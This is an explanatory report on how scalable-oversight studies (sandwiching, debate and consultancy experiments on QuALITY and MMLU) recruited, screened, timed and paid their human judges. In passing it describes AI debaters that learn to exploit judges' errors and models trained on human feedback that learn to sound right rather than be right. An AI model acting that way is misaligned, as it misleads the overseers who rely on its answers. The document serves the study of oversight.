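# How sandwiching and debate studies recruited, trained and paid their human judges

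## What the judges are asked to do, and why it matters who they are

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor. The problem arises because developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a merely plausible one will reward both alike, and the model will learn to give answers that sound right whether or not they are. Researchers have proposed several ways of helping raters, and they test these proposals on people. In each test, a person called the judge has to decide which answer is right without being able to check it unaided.

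Suppose a footbridge has collapsed and an engineer has written a forty-page report about it. The question is whether the bridge fell because the bolts had corroded or because the crowd was too heavy for the deck. The correct answer is the bolts, but a reader can learn this from the report only by reading most of it and understanding the load tables.

### The sandwiching proposal

Nobody can test how well people supervise a system that beats every human expert, because no one could check the results. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising with existing people and models. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Then they look for a way to help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. Cotra's examples were people who cannot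 code supervising a coding model, people who know little economics supervising a model that answers economics questions, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising a translation model.

In the footbridge example, the non-expert is a passer-by, the expert is a structural engineer, and the model has learned a great deal of engineering but sometimes gives wrong answers confidently. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the sandwiching proposal into an experimental design with strict roles. The passer-by may question the model in any way but may not use any help from the engineer, including anything the engineer wrote earlier. The engineer only checks the outcome at the end. If the engineer could help sooner, the experiment would teach little about overseeing a system that surpasses all experts, because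 nobody could provide such help then. In practice, researchers often use an answer key instead of an expert, as Bowman and colleagues did in their own trial with a small team of contractors and a chat assistant.

Cotra guessed that success would depend partly on low-level details, including how judges are selected, how they are trained and how much they practice. One reason to expect this is that the design requires non-experts who are weak enough to need the help but careful enough to use it well, and hiring for one of these traits makes it harder to get the other.

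### Debate and consultancy

In a debate over the footbridge, one debater blames the bolts and the other blames the crowd. They take turns arguing, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this game, with each system trying to win over a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If the debater blaming the crowd claims that the bolts passed inspection, the opponent can point to the line in the report where they failed, and the judge only has to check that line instead of all forty pages. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle only problems in the class NP by direct judging, but with two perfect debaters the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE,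 which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an answer assigned by coin flip and the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the adviser is persuasive and wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

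The choice between consultancy and open consultancy changes how accurate a given judge appears. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 50% in consultancy, but 80% in open consultancy if the adviser picks the right answer 80% of the time, without evaluating the arguments in either case. Kenton and colleagues, using language models as judges, found that advisers in open consultancy were about equally convincing whether they had picked the right or wrong answer. They also warn that ordinary consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a coin flip decides which answer the adviser defends.

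### Three ways to make the judge the weaker party

All these experiments need an expertise gap, in which the debater or model has an advantage over the judge. Researchers create this gap by limiting the judge's time, hiding the text from the judge, or choosing judges who lack knowledge of the subject.

With a time limit, the judge has five minutes to read the footbridge report. Any fluent reader who makes an effort can be the judge, except perhaps speed-readers and practised skimmers, because five minutes may be enough for them. Short timed tasks suit crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms. The debate studies of 2022 recruited crowdworkers to judge written arguments under a time limit.

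If the researchers hide the text, the judge sees only the arguments and whatever lines the debaters quote. Reading speed and education then stop mattering, as long as the judge could not already know the contents. Michael and colleagues used obscure science fiction stories for this reason, and in 91% of their sessions the judge began within five points of even odds. A research team can therefore hire clever people, including colleagues, and keep them for months. It needs judges who are patient and good at asking questions. But every quotation reveals some of the text, so Michael and colleagues reduced the judge's score for each extra round and let nobody judge two questions about the same story. Kenton and colleagues object more fundamentally that hiding a text is an artificial handicap. Future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and mathematics as well, and withholding a document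 from the judge does not reproduce those gaps.

Missing knowledge comes closer to the real situation. The judge has the whole report and an afternoon to read it, but still cannot interpret the load tables. Recruitment is harder because the researchers have to establish what people do not know, and a retired engineer in the pool may not mention their background. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public would recognise, and asked every judge for an answer before showing the debate. Judges can also know too little, because someone who cannot follow the arguments gains nothing from them.

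### QuALITY and the people who tested its questions

Many of these studies take their questions from QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, mostly old science fiction. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it at New York University to test how well language models read. They wanted questions that a reader could not answer by skimming, and used people to identify them.

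Each question went to five annotators under time pressure. An annotator read the question and its four options for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to reveal the passage. The passage stayed on screen for 40 seconds, long enough for a keyword search or two, and the annotator then had 5 more seconds to answer. A blank counted as wrong. Another three or five annotators read the whole passage without a time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of the untimed readers found it clear and the votes produced a single answer. They labelled it hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong. Almost exactly half of the questions were labelled hard.

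The annotators were experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed an entrance test. To apply, a worker needed more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%. The test was a 3,000-word passage with ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous to see whether the worker would notice. Of the 148 people who took it, 45 passed. The test paid $5, plus another $5 for passing. Timed work paid $2.25 for ten questions plus 20 cents per correct answer, which came to just over $17 an hour. Untimed work paid $6.50 per passage plus 50 cents for each question on which the worker matched the majority, or about $16 an hour. One timed question in ten was a catch trial, an easy item that a single search could answer. Workers got 83.8% of these right, so most of them were evidently trying. Pang and colleagues removed 11 workers for low accuracy.

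In the oversight studies that use QuALITY, the "expert" is one of these workers with unlimited time. The 93.5% figure that Bowman and colleagues use for expert performance comes from the majority vote of three such workers, who had all passed a demanding reading test.

The hard label depends on how practised the timed annotators were. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. If all questions were equally difficult and the five annotators answered independently, a majority would fail on 69% of questions at the first-round accuracy and 35% at the last-round accuracy. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the true effect on the labels is unknown, but practice clearly closes part of the gap even with a time limit.

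### What the studies measure

Accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches that share. For example, a judge who claims 80% confidence on ten questions and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers commonly group answers by stated confidence, calculate the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences. Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful as a supervisor, because someone who guesses between two answers and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

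The unaided baseline is the accuracy of judges who answer without the debate, adviser or model. The benefit of the help is aided accuracy minus this baseline, so it depends on who the judges are. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one about the footbridge, each with two possible answers, and that the help lets an attentive judge answer half of the questions they don't already know. The judge guesses on the other half.

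| Judge | Right without help | Right with help | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, knows none of the answers | 50 | 75 | 25 points |
| Attentive, already knows 60 answers | 80 | 90 | 10 points |
| Knows none, clicks at random on 60 questions | 50 | 60 | 10 points |

The help is equally good in all three rows. In general, if the judge already knows a share *k* of the answers, is careless on a share *c* of the questions, and the help settles a share *h* of what remains unknown, the expected benefit is (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*)*h*/2. Knowledge and carelessness reduce the benefit in the same way, so someone who reads only the last column cannot tell the half-trained engineer from the careless judge. The careless judge may even hide the benefit altogether, because with 100 answers in each condition, the standard error on a difference between 50% and 60% is about seven points, and a real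 gain of ten points could easily be mistaken for noise.

An able judge can also push the result the other way. The arithmetic above assumes that the judge adds nothing to the help, but a judge may know things the model does not, and then the pair does well partly because of the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and concluded that such knowledge had likely contributed. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

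### Irving and Askell's case for experiments on people

The 2018 debate proposal acknowledged that its success involves empirical questions about humans. Its one reported experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier saw only six pixels of a picture, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is evidence that debate can work when the judge has no prejudices for the debaters to exploit.

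*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why people might be different. Training rewards a debater only for winning, so the debater will learn whatever persuades the judge. Honest argument wins if the judge drops a mistaken belief once somebody exposes it, but if the judge clings to the belief, the best strategy is to reinforce the mistake. Debate would then amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses, and it may work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Nobody knew whether people are above that threshold, and Irving and Askell saw no way to find out except by experiment. They called the threshold itself an intuition, and said that the zone between success and failure could be very wide or that the threshold could vary from question to question.

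The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so the researchers proposed that people play every part. They had tried this informally. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judges ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side.

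Irving and Askell's open questions about judges included how good untrained people are, whether a filter can find the good ones, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training or teamwork helps. They drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found amateur forecasters who outpredicted many professionals for years, and had shown that brief training in probability still helped a year or more later. Irving and Askell hoped to find similar "superjudges". They were content to drop participants who gave poor data, so long as the filter did not introduce too much bias, because they wanted to get the best judgment out of people rather than describe the average person. An experiment run this way can show that suitable judges exist, but it provides much less evidence about how a random rater would do.

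They also saw that a judge's score depends on how skilled the debaters are. Any judge looks perceptive when the dishonest debater argues badly, so the debaters have to be good before the judge's accuracy means much.

Later theory still depends on facts about people. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes a form of debate in which a debater can win exactly when some argument for its side survives errors in a fraction ε of the human judgments. The size of ε is one such fact, and a commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure it on questions that have no answer key. Irving and Askell's approach was to start with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, as with the footbridge, and work up to harder ones. They also wanted to test whether a judge's skill carries over to the harder questions.

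## Timed crowdworkers judging written arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University tried a reduced version of the all-human debates that Irving and Askell had proposed. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and hired freelance writers to argue for one right and one wrong answer to each. Each side got one argument and no chance to reply. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

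A time limit handicapped the judges. Bowman (2022), the group's leader, wrote in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a short post about the results, that reading a passage properly takes about 20 minutes. The group hoped to find a way for people to answer questions reliably in less time. Language models of the time handled long texts poorly, so skilled people wrote the arguments instead.

### The writers

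The writers came from the freelancing platform Upwork. Of 112 applicants, Parrish and colleagues invited 26 to a qualification task, and 24 finished it. For $36, each candidate worked through a tutorial passage with ten example arguments, then wrote ten arguments about a new passage. Two of the researchers scored these arguments on how convincing they were, how useful their quotations were, and how closely a judge would have to read. The team hired the 14 highest scorers.

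For each question, a writer defended one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and picked one to three quotations ("snippets") of up to 250 characters each from the passage. The wrong answer was always a tempting one that either at least three of QuALITY's five timed annotators had chosen or more than half of the readers with unlimited time had named the best wrong option. The researchers did not tell writers which answer was correct, but anyone who had read the passage could usually work it out.

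Writers earned $18 per passage, which took about an hour, plus bonuses. Five judges voted on each question, and the writer received 10 cents for every judge who chose their argument if it defended the right answer, or 50 cents if it defended the wrong one. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per passage, which brought writers to $21.04 an hour after Upwork's fees. The larger bonus was meant to make up for the difficulty of defending a wrong answer. But if judges are right 70% of the time, a writer can expect 35 cents for defending a right answer and 75 cents for defending a wrong one (own calculation), so writers had a good financial reason to mislead the judges.

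### The judges and their screening

Parrish and colleagues recruited the judges on Mechanical Turk. Workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating to take the entrance test, which had five passages of 105 to 184 words, each with two multiple-choice questions. The test took eight to ten minutes and paid $2, plus $1 for passing, which required a score of 90%. Of the 400 test-takers, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge.

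This test was easier than the one for QuALITY's own annotators, which fewer than a third of candidates passed. It also measured a somewhat different skill from the one the job required. Passing showed that a worker could understand a paragraph or two, but judges had to find the relevant part of a text about thirty times as long, under a time limit, while weighing two writers' competing arguments.

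### A judge's 90 seconds

The judge first saw only the question and the two answers, and could read them for as long as they liked. Pressing a button started the timer and revealed the passage, along with each side's argument and snippets from it. Clicking on a snippet scrolled the passage to the quoted words and highlighted them. After 90 seconds everything but the question and answers disappeared, and the judge had another 30 seconds to choose. A blank counted as wrong. The judge learned straight away whether their answer was correct.

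The task had three versions. In one, judges had only the passage. In another they had the passage and the snippets, and in the full version they had the arguments too. Three different workers judged each question in each version. Workers rotated through the versions over three rounds, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one version. Nobody saw the same question twice.

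About one task in ten was a catch trial. For judges who saw only the passage, the researchers reused catch trials from QuALITY. For the others, they took an argument or snippets from a different question and attached them to the wrong answer, so a judge who noticed the mismatch would choose correctly. Once a worker had done five catch trials in one version, the researchers barred them if their accuracy on these was below 60%. They barred 6.2% of workers this way. Among workers who did at least five catch trials, the median accuracy was 88.9%.

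That median is good evidence that most regular judges were paying some attention, but the exclusion rule was weak. Someone who clicks at random on five two-answer questions has an even chance of getting three or more right and passing the first check. A judge also had to do around 50 tasks to see five catch trials. On the questions in the released data, the average judge did about 23 tasks in each version (own calculation), so many judges never reached the check. The busiest judges did reach it, and they supplied a large part of the answers, which makes the weakness less serious.

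### Snippets helped, arguments did not

The researchers published separate accuracy figures for each method they had used to pick the wrong answer. About half of the questions fall in the first row.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed annotators and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
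| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by four to ten points, and adding the arguments lowered it by two to five. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. That is the safer reading, but the figures make a benefit large enough to matter unlikely. The released data contain 1,472 questions, so each version of the task received roughly 4,400 judgments. If these were independent, the standard error on a difference between two versions would be about one point. It is somewhat larger because the same workers answered many questions, but a five-point gain from the arguments would still have been hard to miss.

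The judges also had room to improve. Bowman puts the accuracy of people who read the whole passage and choose from four answers at about 90%. The judges who had only the passage scored more than 20 points lower, even though they chose between just two answers.

The arguments did affect which answers judges chose. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 points more likely to pick its answer, compared with judges who saw only the passage. Each extra snippet raised the likelihood by 4.2 points when judges saw the arguments and by 2.8 points when they did not. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about the same length, so length did not indicate which answer was right. At least some judges seem to have responded to the amount of evidence rather than its quality.

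*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar difference between evidence and argument when people recruited on Prolific checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Showing them only the search results and quotations led to more appropriate trust, while adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much.

In the table, the questions that had fooled QuALITY's timed annotators were the easiest for Parrish and colleagues' judges, who were also hurried and should have found them the hardest. Parrish and colleagues have no convincing explanation, but point out that their judges had twice as long to search and two fewer answers to consider.

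### Whether the pay rewarded care or speed

Judges earned 15 cents for each task and another 40 cents if they were right. Parrish and colleagues kept the base low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, and calculated that a judge who took 90 seconds per task and got 65% right would make $16.40 an hour. In general, a judge who takes *t* seconds per task and is right with probability *a* earns (3600/*t*) × (0.15 + 0.40*a*) dollars an hour. The first row of the table below is the published example, and the others are this report's own calculations from the same rates.

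| Seconds per task | Share right | Pay per task | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65% | $0.41 | $16.40 |
| 90 | 50% (guessing) | $0.35 | $14.00 |
| 90 | 100% | $0.55 | $22.00 |
| 60 | 70% | $0.43 | $25.80 |
| 60 | 50% (guessing) | $0.35 | $21.00 |
| 15 | 50% (guessing) | $0.35 | $84.00 |

Judging carefully paid a little more per task than guessing, but working fast paid far more per hour. A judge who got 70% right in 60 seconds per task earned 43 cents a task. If the same judge took 90 seconds, pay would have to rise to 64.5 cents just to match the original hourly rate, and the maximum was 55. A judge who guessed and spent less than 57 seconds per task earned more per hour than one who took 90 seconds and got every answer right.

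Cutting the base pay further would not have solved this, because someone guessing between two answers still collects half of the bonuses, whatever their size. Under the actual scheme, a guesser made 85% as much per task as a judge with 65% accuracy. With no base pay, the figure would still have been 77%. To make guessing worthless, the scheme would have had to penalize wrong answers.

Workers had other reasons not to guess. Those who failed the catch trials could lose access to the work, and people with thousands of approved tasks have a reputation to protect. This second motive is stronger than it may sound. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had Mechanical Turk workers look for 20 spelling mistakes in an article. Workers who knew they would be paid if they found just one mistake found 1.5 fewer than those who had no such guarantee. Workers apparently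 act as if poor work might go unpaid, even when nobody has told them so.

The judges worked fairly fast. Their median time from starting the timer was 69 seconds with only the passage, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two arguments at the full 500 characters each come to about 170 words, which would take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, yet the arguments added only three seconds to the median. Either the judges skimmed them, or they read them and spent less time on the passage.

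It is less clear that haste did any harm, since judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than the others. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where bonuses did not improve the work. In proofreading and in spotting differences between pictures, workers who took longer did better, and a bonus for good work improved the results. In transcribing speech, time and quality were unrelated and a bonus changed nothing, even though workers got only about 75% of the words right. Transcribing handwriting gave much the same result, but most workers were already near the maximum score. Judging by these results, a better bonus would probably not have made the judges much more accurate. The evidence is only suggestive, because a comparison between workers can hide a benefit of time if the slow ones are also the weaker readers, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that their comparison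 across tasks is causal.

Later studies of people working with AI also found that pay had little or no effect. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered questions with the help of a chatbot. Their accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with a small bonus for right answers in 19 of 27 comparisons. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables that an AI had filled in, and paying the top performers extra did not improve accuracy.

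### Longer limits, practice and individual differences

The researchers tested the effect of the time limit on a separate group. They needed judges while the writers were still working, to give them feedback and calculate their bonuses, and they chose these pilot judges more strictly than the main group. The first test had 15 questions on a 3,500-word passage and paid $5, plus $3 for passing. Of the 140 people who took it, 77 scored above 85%. The second was a trial of the timed task with extra catch trials, in which 68 people completed at least 24 tasks. To qualify, they had to beat chance in at least two of the three versions and miss no more than one catch trial. Fifty-seven people did, of whom 55 took part and 42 worked in all three rounds.

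These judges began with 60 seconds per question. Several complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so in the second round the researchers gave them 90 seconds on half of the questions. Accuracy rose very slightly. In the third round, the limit was 120 seconds on half of the questions and 90 on the other half, and judges were, if anything, a little less accurate with 120. Any benefit from longer limits went mostly to judges who had only the passage and presumably used the extra time to search it.

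The arguments therefore do not seem to have failed because workers had one minute rather than two. But two minutes is only a tenth of the time it takes to read the passage. Parrish and colleagues concede that it may still have been too short, and that workers may have rushed just as they did with one minute.

Accuracy improved modestly with practice, rising by about four points between the first ten tasks and the last ten among workers who did at least 50 tasks in one version. The rise was similar in all three versions, which suggests that workers were getting used to the format rather than learning to judge arguments. By comparison, QuALITY's annotators had improved by almost 19 points over their rounds of timed work.

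The judges also differed a good deal in accuracy, and the differences partly persisted from one version to the next. A worker's accuracy with only the passage correlated at 0.43 with their accuracy with snippets and arguments, and at 0.30 with their accuracy with snippets alone. The correlation between the two versions with snippets was just 0.15. Some people are evidently better at finding things in a text. We can't tell how much better from these figures, because they include workers who did as few as ten tasks in a version, and luck alone moves a score on ten questions by about 15 points either way. The figures also aren't evidence of a separate talent for judging arguments, which Irving and Askell had hoped to find in their "superjudges".

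### What the judges made of the arguments

Parrish and colleagues paid for a follow-up survey of everyone who had done at least ten tasks in each version. Of the 102 who qualified, 91 replied. Fifty-one said they had chosen to use the arguments. Twenty-one did not trust the arguments, and had either ignored them from the start or stopped using them partway through after being misled too often. The other 19 fitted neither group.

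Nearly a quarter of these judges ignored both debaters and so were in effect doing the snippets-only version, but their results are included in the average for the full version. The researchers had not intended this. Ignoring two strangers is sensible when one of them is sure to be misleading you, and immediate feedback would have taught some judges to do it.

This dilutes any benefit of the arguments, but it cannot account for the result, because judges who said they used the arguments did no better than those who said they ignored them. Judges who said they read the snippets, however, were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't. Both comparisons rely on judges correctly describing their own habits some time later.

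Bowman's explanation was that a single round of arguments needs "an extremely careful judge", which the time limit ruled out. He expected debates with several rounds to require less care, especially if the judge could influence their direction. Commenting on his post, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several rounds could handle these questions. If they could not, he said, that would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. Another commenter, Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story, was more doubtful. She wrote that when a question depends on what a text implies, debaters often cannot say what gave them their impression, so they have nothing to show the judge.

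### A second round, with fewer and better-paid risks

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), kept the passages, the questions and the first round of arguments, and added a rebuttal to each argument. In the footbridge case, the writer defending the bolts would now have to answer the other writer's point about the crowd.

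The new writers again came from Upwork. Thirty-two people applied, 14 completed a trial of 15 rebuttals, and the researchers hired the best of them (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix). The base pay was still $18 a passage. Writers defending the right answer also got 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while those defending a wrong answer got 75 cents for each judge who chose it or declined to answer. With bonuses, writers made about $20 an hour.

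To make sure judges would finish whole batches of work, Parrish and colleagues moved from Mechanical Turk to Upwork and advertised worldwide for people with strong written English. Applicants described their experience with reading tests, said whether they found logic or evidence more helpful in assessing an argument, and wrote a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. Of 144 applicants, 56 were rated strong hires. The researchers chose 32 of these, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

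The 32 then did a pilot, and only the 16 most accurate stayed for the main experiment. This is close to the filtering for good judges that Irving and Askell proposed. The researchers describe data from this task as very noisy, so some of the 16 were probably lucky rather than good, but as a group they should still have been better than the 32.

Parrish and colleagues also used the pilot to set the time limit. Judges gave a first opinion with no time limit and no passage, using either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments. They gave a second opinion after the second round, and a third with up to five minutes to look at the passage. The better half of the judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first opinion and 117 seconds on the passage. The Mechanical Turk judges had spent a median of 57 seconds on the same arguments and the passage together. The researchers settled on five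 minutes for each of two judgments, which gave all but the slowest judges time to read everything and still search the text.

The main experiment compared judging with and without the arguments. Every judge had the passage and the snippets. There was no passage-only version, because the first study had already shown that snippets help. Judges answered on a seven-point slider, from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with the middle position for abstaining. A wrong answer now cost money. The amounts below are in cents per judgment, and the second scheme later replaced the first.

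| Position of the slider | Simple scheme | Scheme encouraging abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | +60 | +45 |
| Right, moderately confident | +45 | +40 |
| Right, slightly confident | +30 | +35 |
| Abstained | +15 | +20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 | −17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 | −33 |
| Wrong, fully confident | −60 | −55 |

Both schemes work roughly like a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they report their probabilities honestly. Parrish and colleagues wanted judges to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure under the simple scheme, and to go to the end of the slider only above 70%. The actual break-even points are about 57% and 67% (own calculation). For the later scheme they aimed at 75% and 85%, and the break-even points are about 71% and 81%. A judge who guessed with full confidence would on average earn nothing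 under the simple scheme and lose five cents per guess under the later one, compared with a gain of 35 cents under the Mechanical Turk scheme. The study does not report the judges' base pay, so their hourly earnings and how much these sums mattered to them are unknown.

Judges also had reasons besides money not to abstain. Under the simple scheme, they were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a $5 survey that 28 of the original 32 answered, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought the job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. So when the researchers changed the bonuses, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

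The results after both rounds were as follows. The last column leaves out abstentions and is an own calculation.

| Scheme | Judges had | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Encouraging abstention | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
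| Encouraging abstention | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments did not help under either scheme. Under the simple one, they seem to have slightly reduced accuracy, and judges who read them were more often confidently wrong, but none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The rebuttals did not help either. Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the second round and 72.2% after it. Under the other scheme, their accuracy rose by four points, but it also rose by more than three points for judges who saw no arguments.

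The degrees of freedom in one of the reported tests correspond to only 13 judges, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. It was less likely to miss a large benefit, and the quality of the writing does not obviously explain why none appeared. Members of the team reread four of the passages and rated everything written about them. All four kinds of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. The raters did notice that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these could be defended, which is much the same difficulty that Barnes had described.

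Judges in the second study were right more often when they answered than the Mechanical Turk workers had been, by roughly seven points with snippets alone. The improvement could come from the stricter selection, the longer time limit, the penalty for mistakes or the freedom to skip hard questions, but these all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The arguments were still not useful, which counts against the idea that careless or hurried judges caused the first result, since the second group had time to read and a reason to be careful.

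The passage stayed on the screen in both studies. Michael and colleagues, who give the time limit as 90 seconds for both, suspect that judges had little need of the arguments because they could skim the text. Carro and colleagues, whose own human judges did gain from debate, cite the two studies as evidence about short debates on QuALITY, and the results show little beyond that. After the second study, Bowman was still broadly optimistic about debate, but no longer on this task or under these limits on time and discussion.

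## A ten-person contractor team working with a chat assistant

In November 2022, a few weeks after the second debate study, Bowman published a more encouraging result. He was now working at the AI company Anthropic, where he and his colleagues replaced the two opposing writers with a chat assistant that participants could question however they liked. The team tested whether people working with an unreliable model could answer hard questions better than the model alone, and better than they could by themselves. People using the assistant beat both by a wide margin, but the published figures come from only eight people.

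### Ten contractors and two sets of questions

Anthropic hired the participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, where specialists qualified, trained and paid them. Bowman and colleagues do not say how many people applied, what tests the participants passed or what training they had. Parrish and colleagues had described all of this in detail for their own judges.

Surge paid participants at least $20 per hour of active work, with no reward for right answers. Hourly pay removed the incentive to rush that the Mechanical Turk judges had faced, but it didn't reward care. Bowman and colleagues thought that everyone made a serious effort, and each participant sent them several pages of questions and comments. Still, chatting with an assistant is probably more interesting than working through 100 exam questions alone. If participants tried harder when they had the assistant, the results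 overstate how much it helped.

The contractors were split into two groups of five, one working on QuALITY and the other on MMLU. Everyone in a group answered the same 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. MMLU is a set of 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected the questions from practice exams and other free sources. Mechanical Turk workers without special training got 34.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 90%, using top exam-takers' scores where available and educated guesses elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues did not compare their contractors with the Mechanical Turk workers because they believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants.

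### Instructions, time limits and the reset button

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. In the QuALITY task, the passage appeared at the top of the conversation, available to both the participant and the assistant. The instructions told participants not to read it from start to finish, and suggested asking the assistant for quotations, a summary, the best arguments for and against each answer, or criticism of its own replies. The instructions also warned that anyone who simply asked for the answer would be right less than three quarters of the time, and said the researchers wanted to see whether people could reach 80 or 90%. The MMLU group had slightly different instructions.

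The warning gave participants a rough idea of how reliable the assistant was, which the supervisor of a new system might not have, and the target gave them a result to aim for. Both probably made participants more accurate when they used the assistant.

Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, including time spent chatting. When time ran out, the interface submitted whichever answer they had selected. The limit was meant to keep unaided scores low, and a longer one would have left the assistant less room to improve them.

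Even so, the unaided scores were surprisingly low. The four participants in the published average got 48.6% right, while QuALITY's own timed annotators eventually reached 58.4% with only 45 seconds. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the participants had more than six times as long and should have scored higher. The annotators had more practice at searching and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

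Participants had no time limit on MMLU, which favours the assisted condition. Extra time lets a participant question the assistant more thoroughly, but it barely helps someone working alone who has never studied property law and isn't allowed to search the web.

A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation but left the old messages on the participant's screen. The assistant tended not to contradict its earlier replies, so one mistake could affect all the later ones. Participants could use resets to ask about each answer separately and see whether the replies conflicted. The MMLU group reset the conversation twice per question on average, but the QuALITY group almost never did, probably because of the time limit.

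Resetting the conversation exposes only the mistakes that the assistant doesn't repeat. One participant had to identify which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked whether it was the laissez-faire style, then reset and asked whether it was the authoritarian one. The assistant said no both times, so the participant chose the democratic style, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

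### Showing the answers and working with the assistant first

Participants saw the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the sandwiching design, because a real supervisor has no answer key and must decide alone when a method has become reliable. They allowed it so that participants could see which strategies worked. Participants learned, for example, to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. This feedback could make the assistant seem more useful than it would be without an answer key.

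To check for learning, Bowman and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the assisted work. Five of the eight participants improved, and the average gain was 0.7 points. This is weak evidence that the feedback had little effect. With 50 questions in each half, the standard error on the average gain is about three points (own calculation), so a true gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. Anything participants learned in their first few questions would also barely affect this comparison.

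Everyone finished all 100 assisted questions before starting the unaided ones. Bowman and colleagues point out that any learning would therefore have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful. Fatigue and reliance on the assistant, however, would have had the opposite effect.

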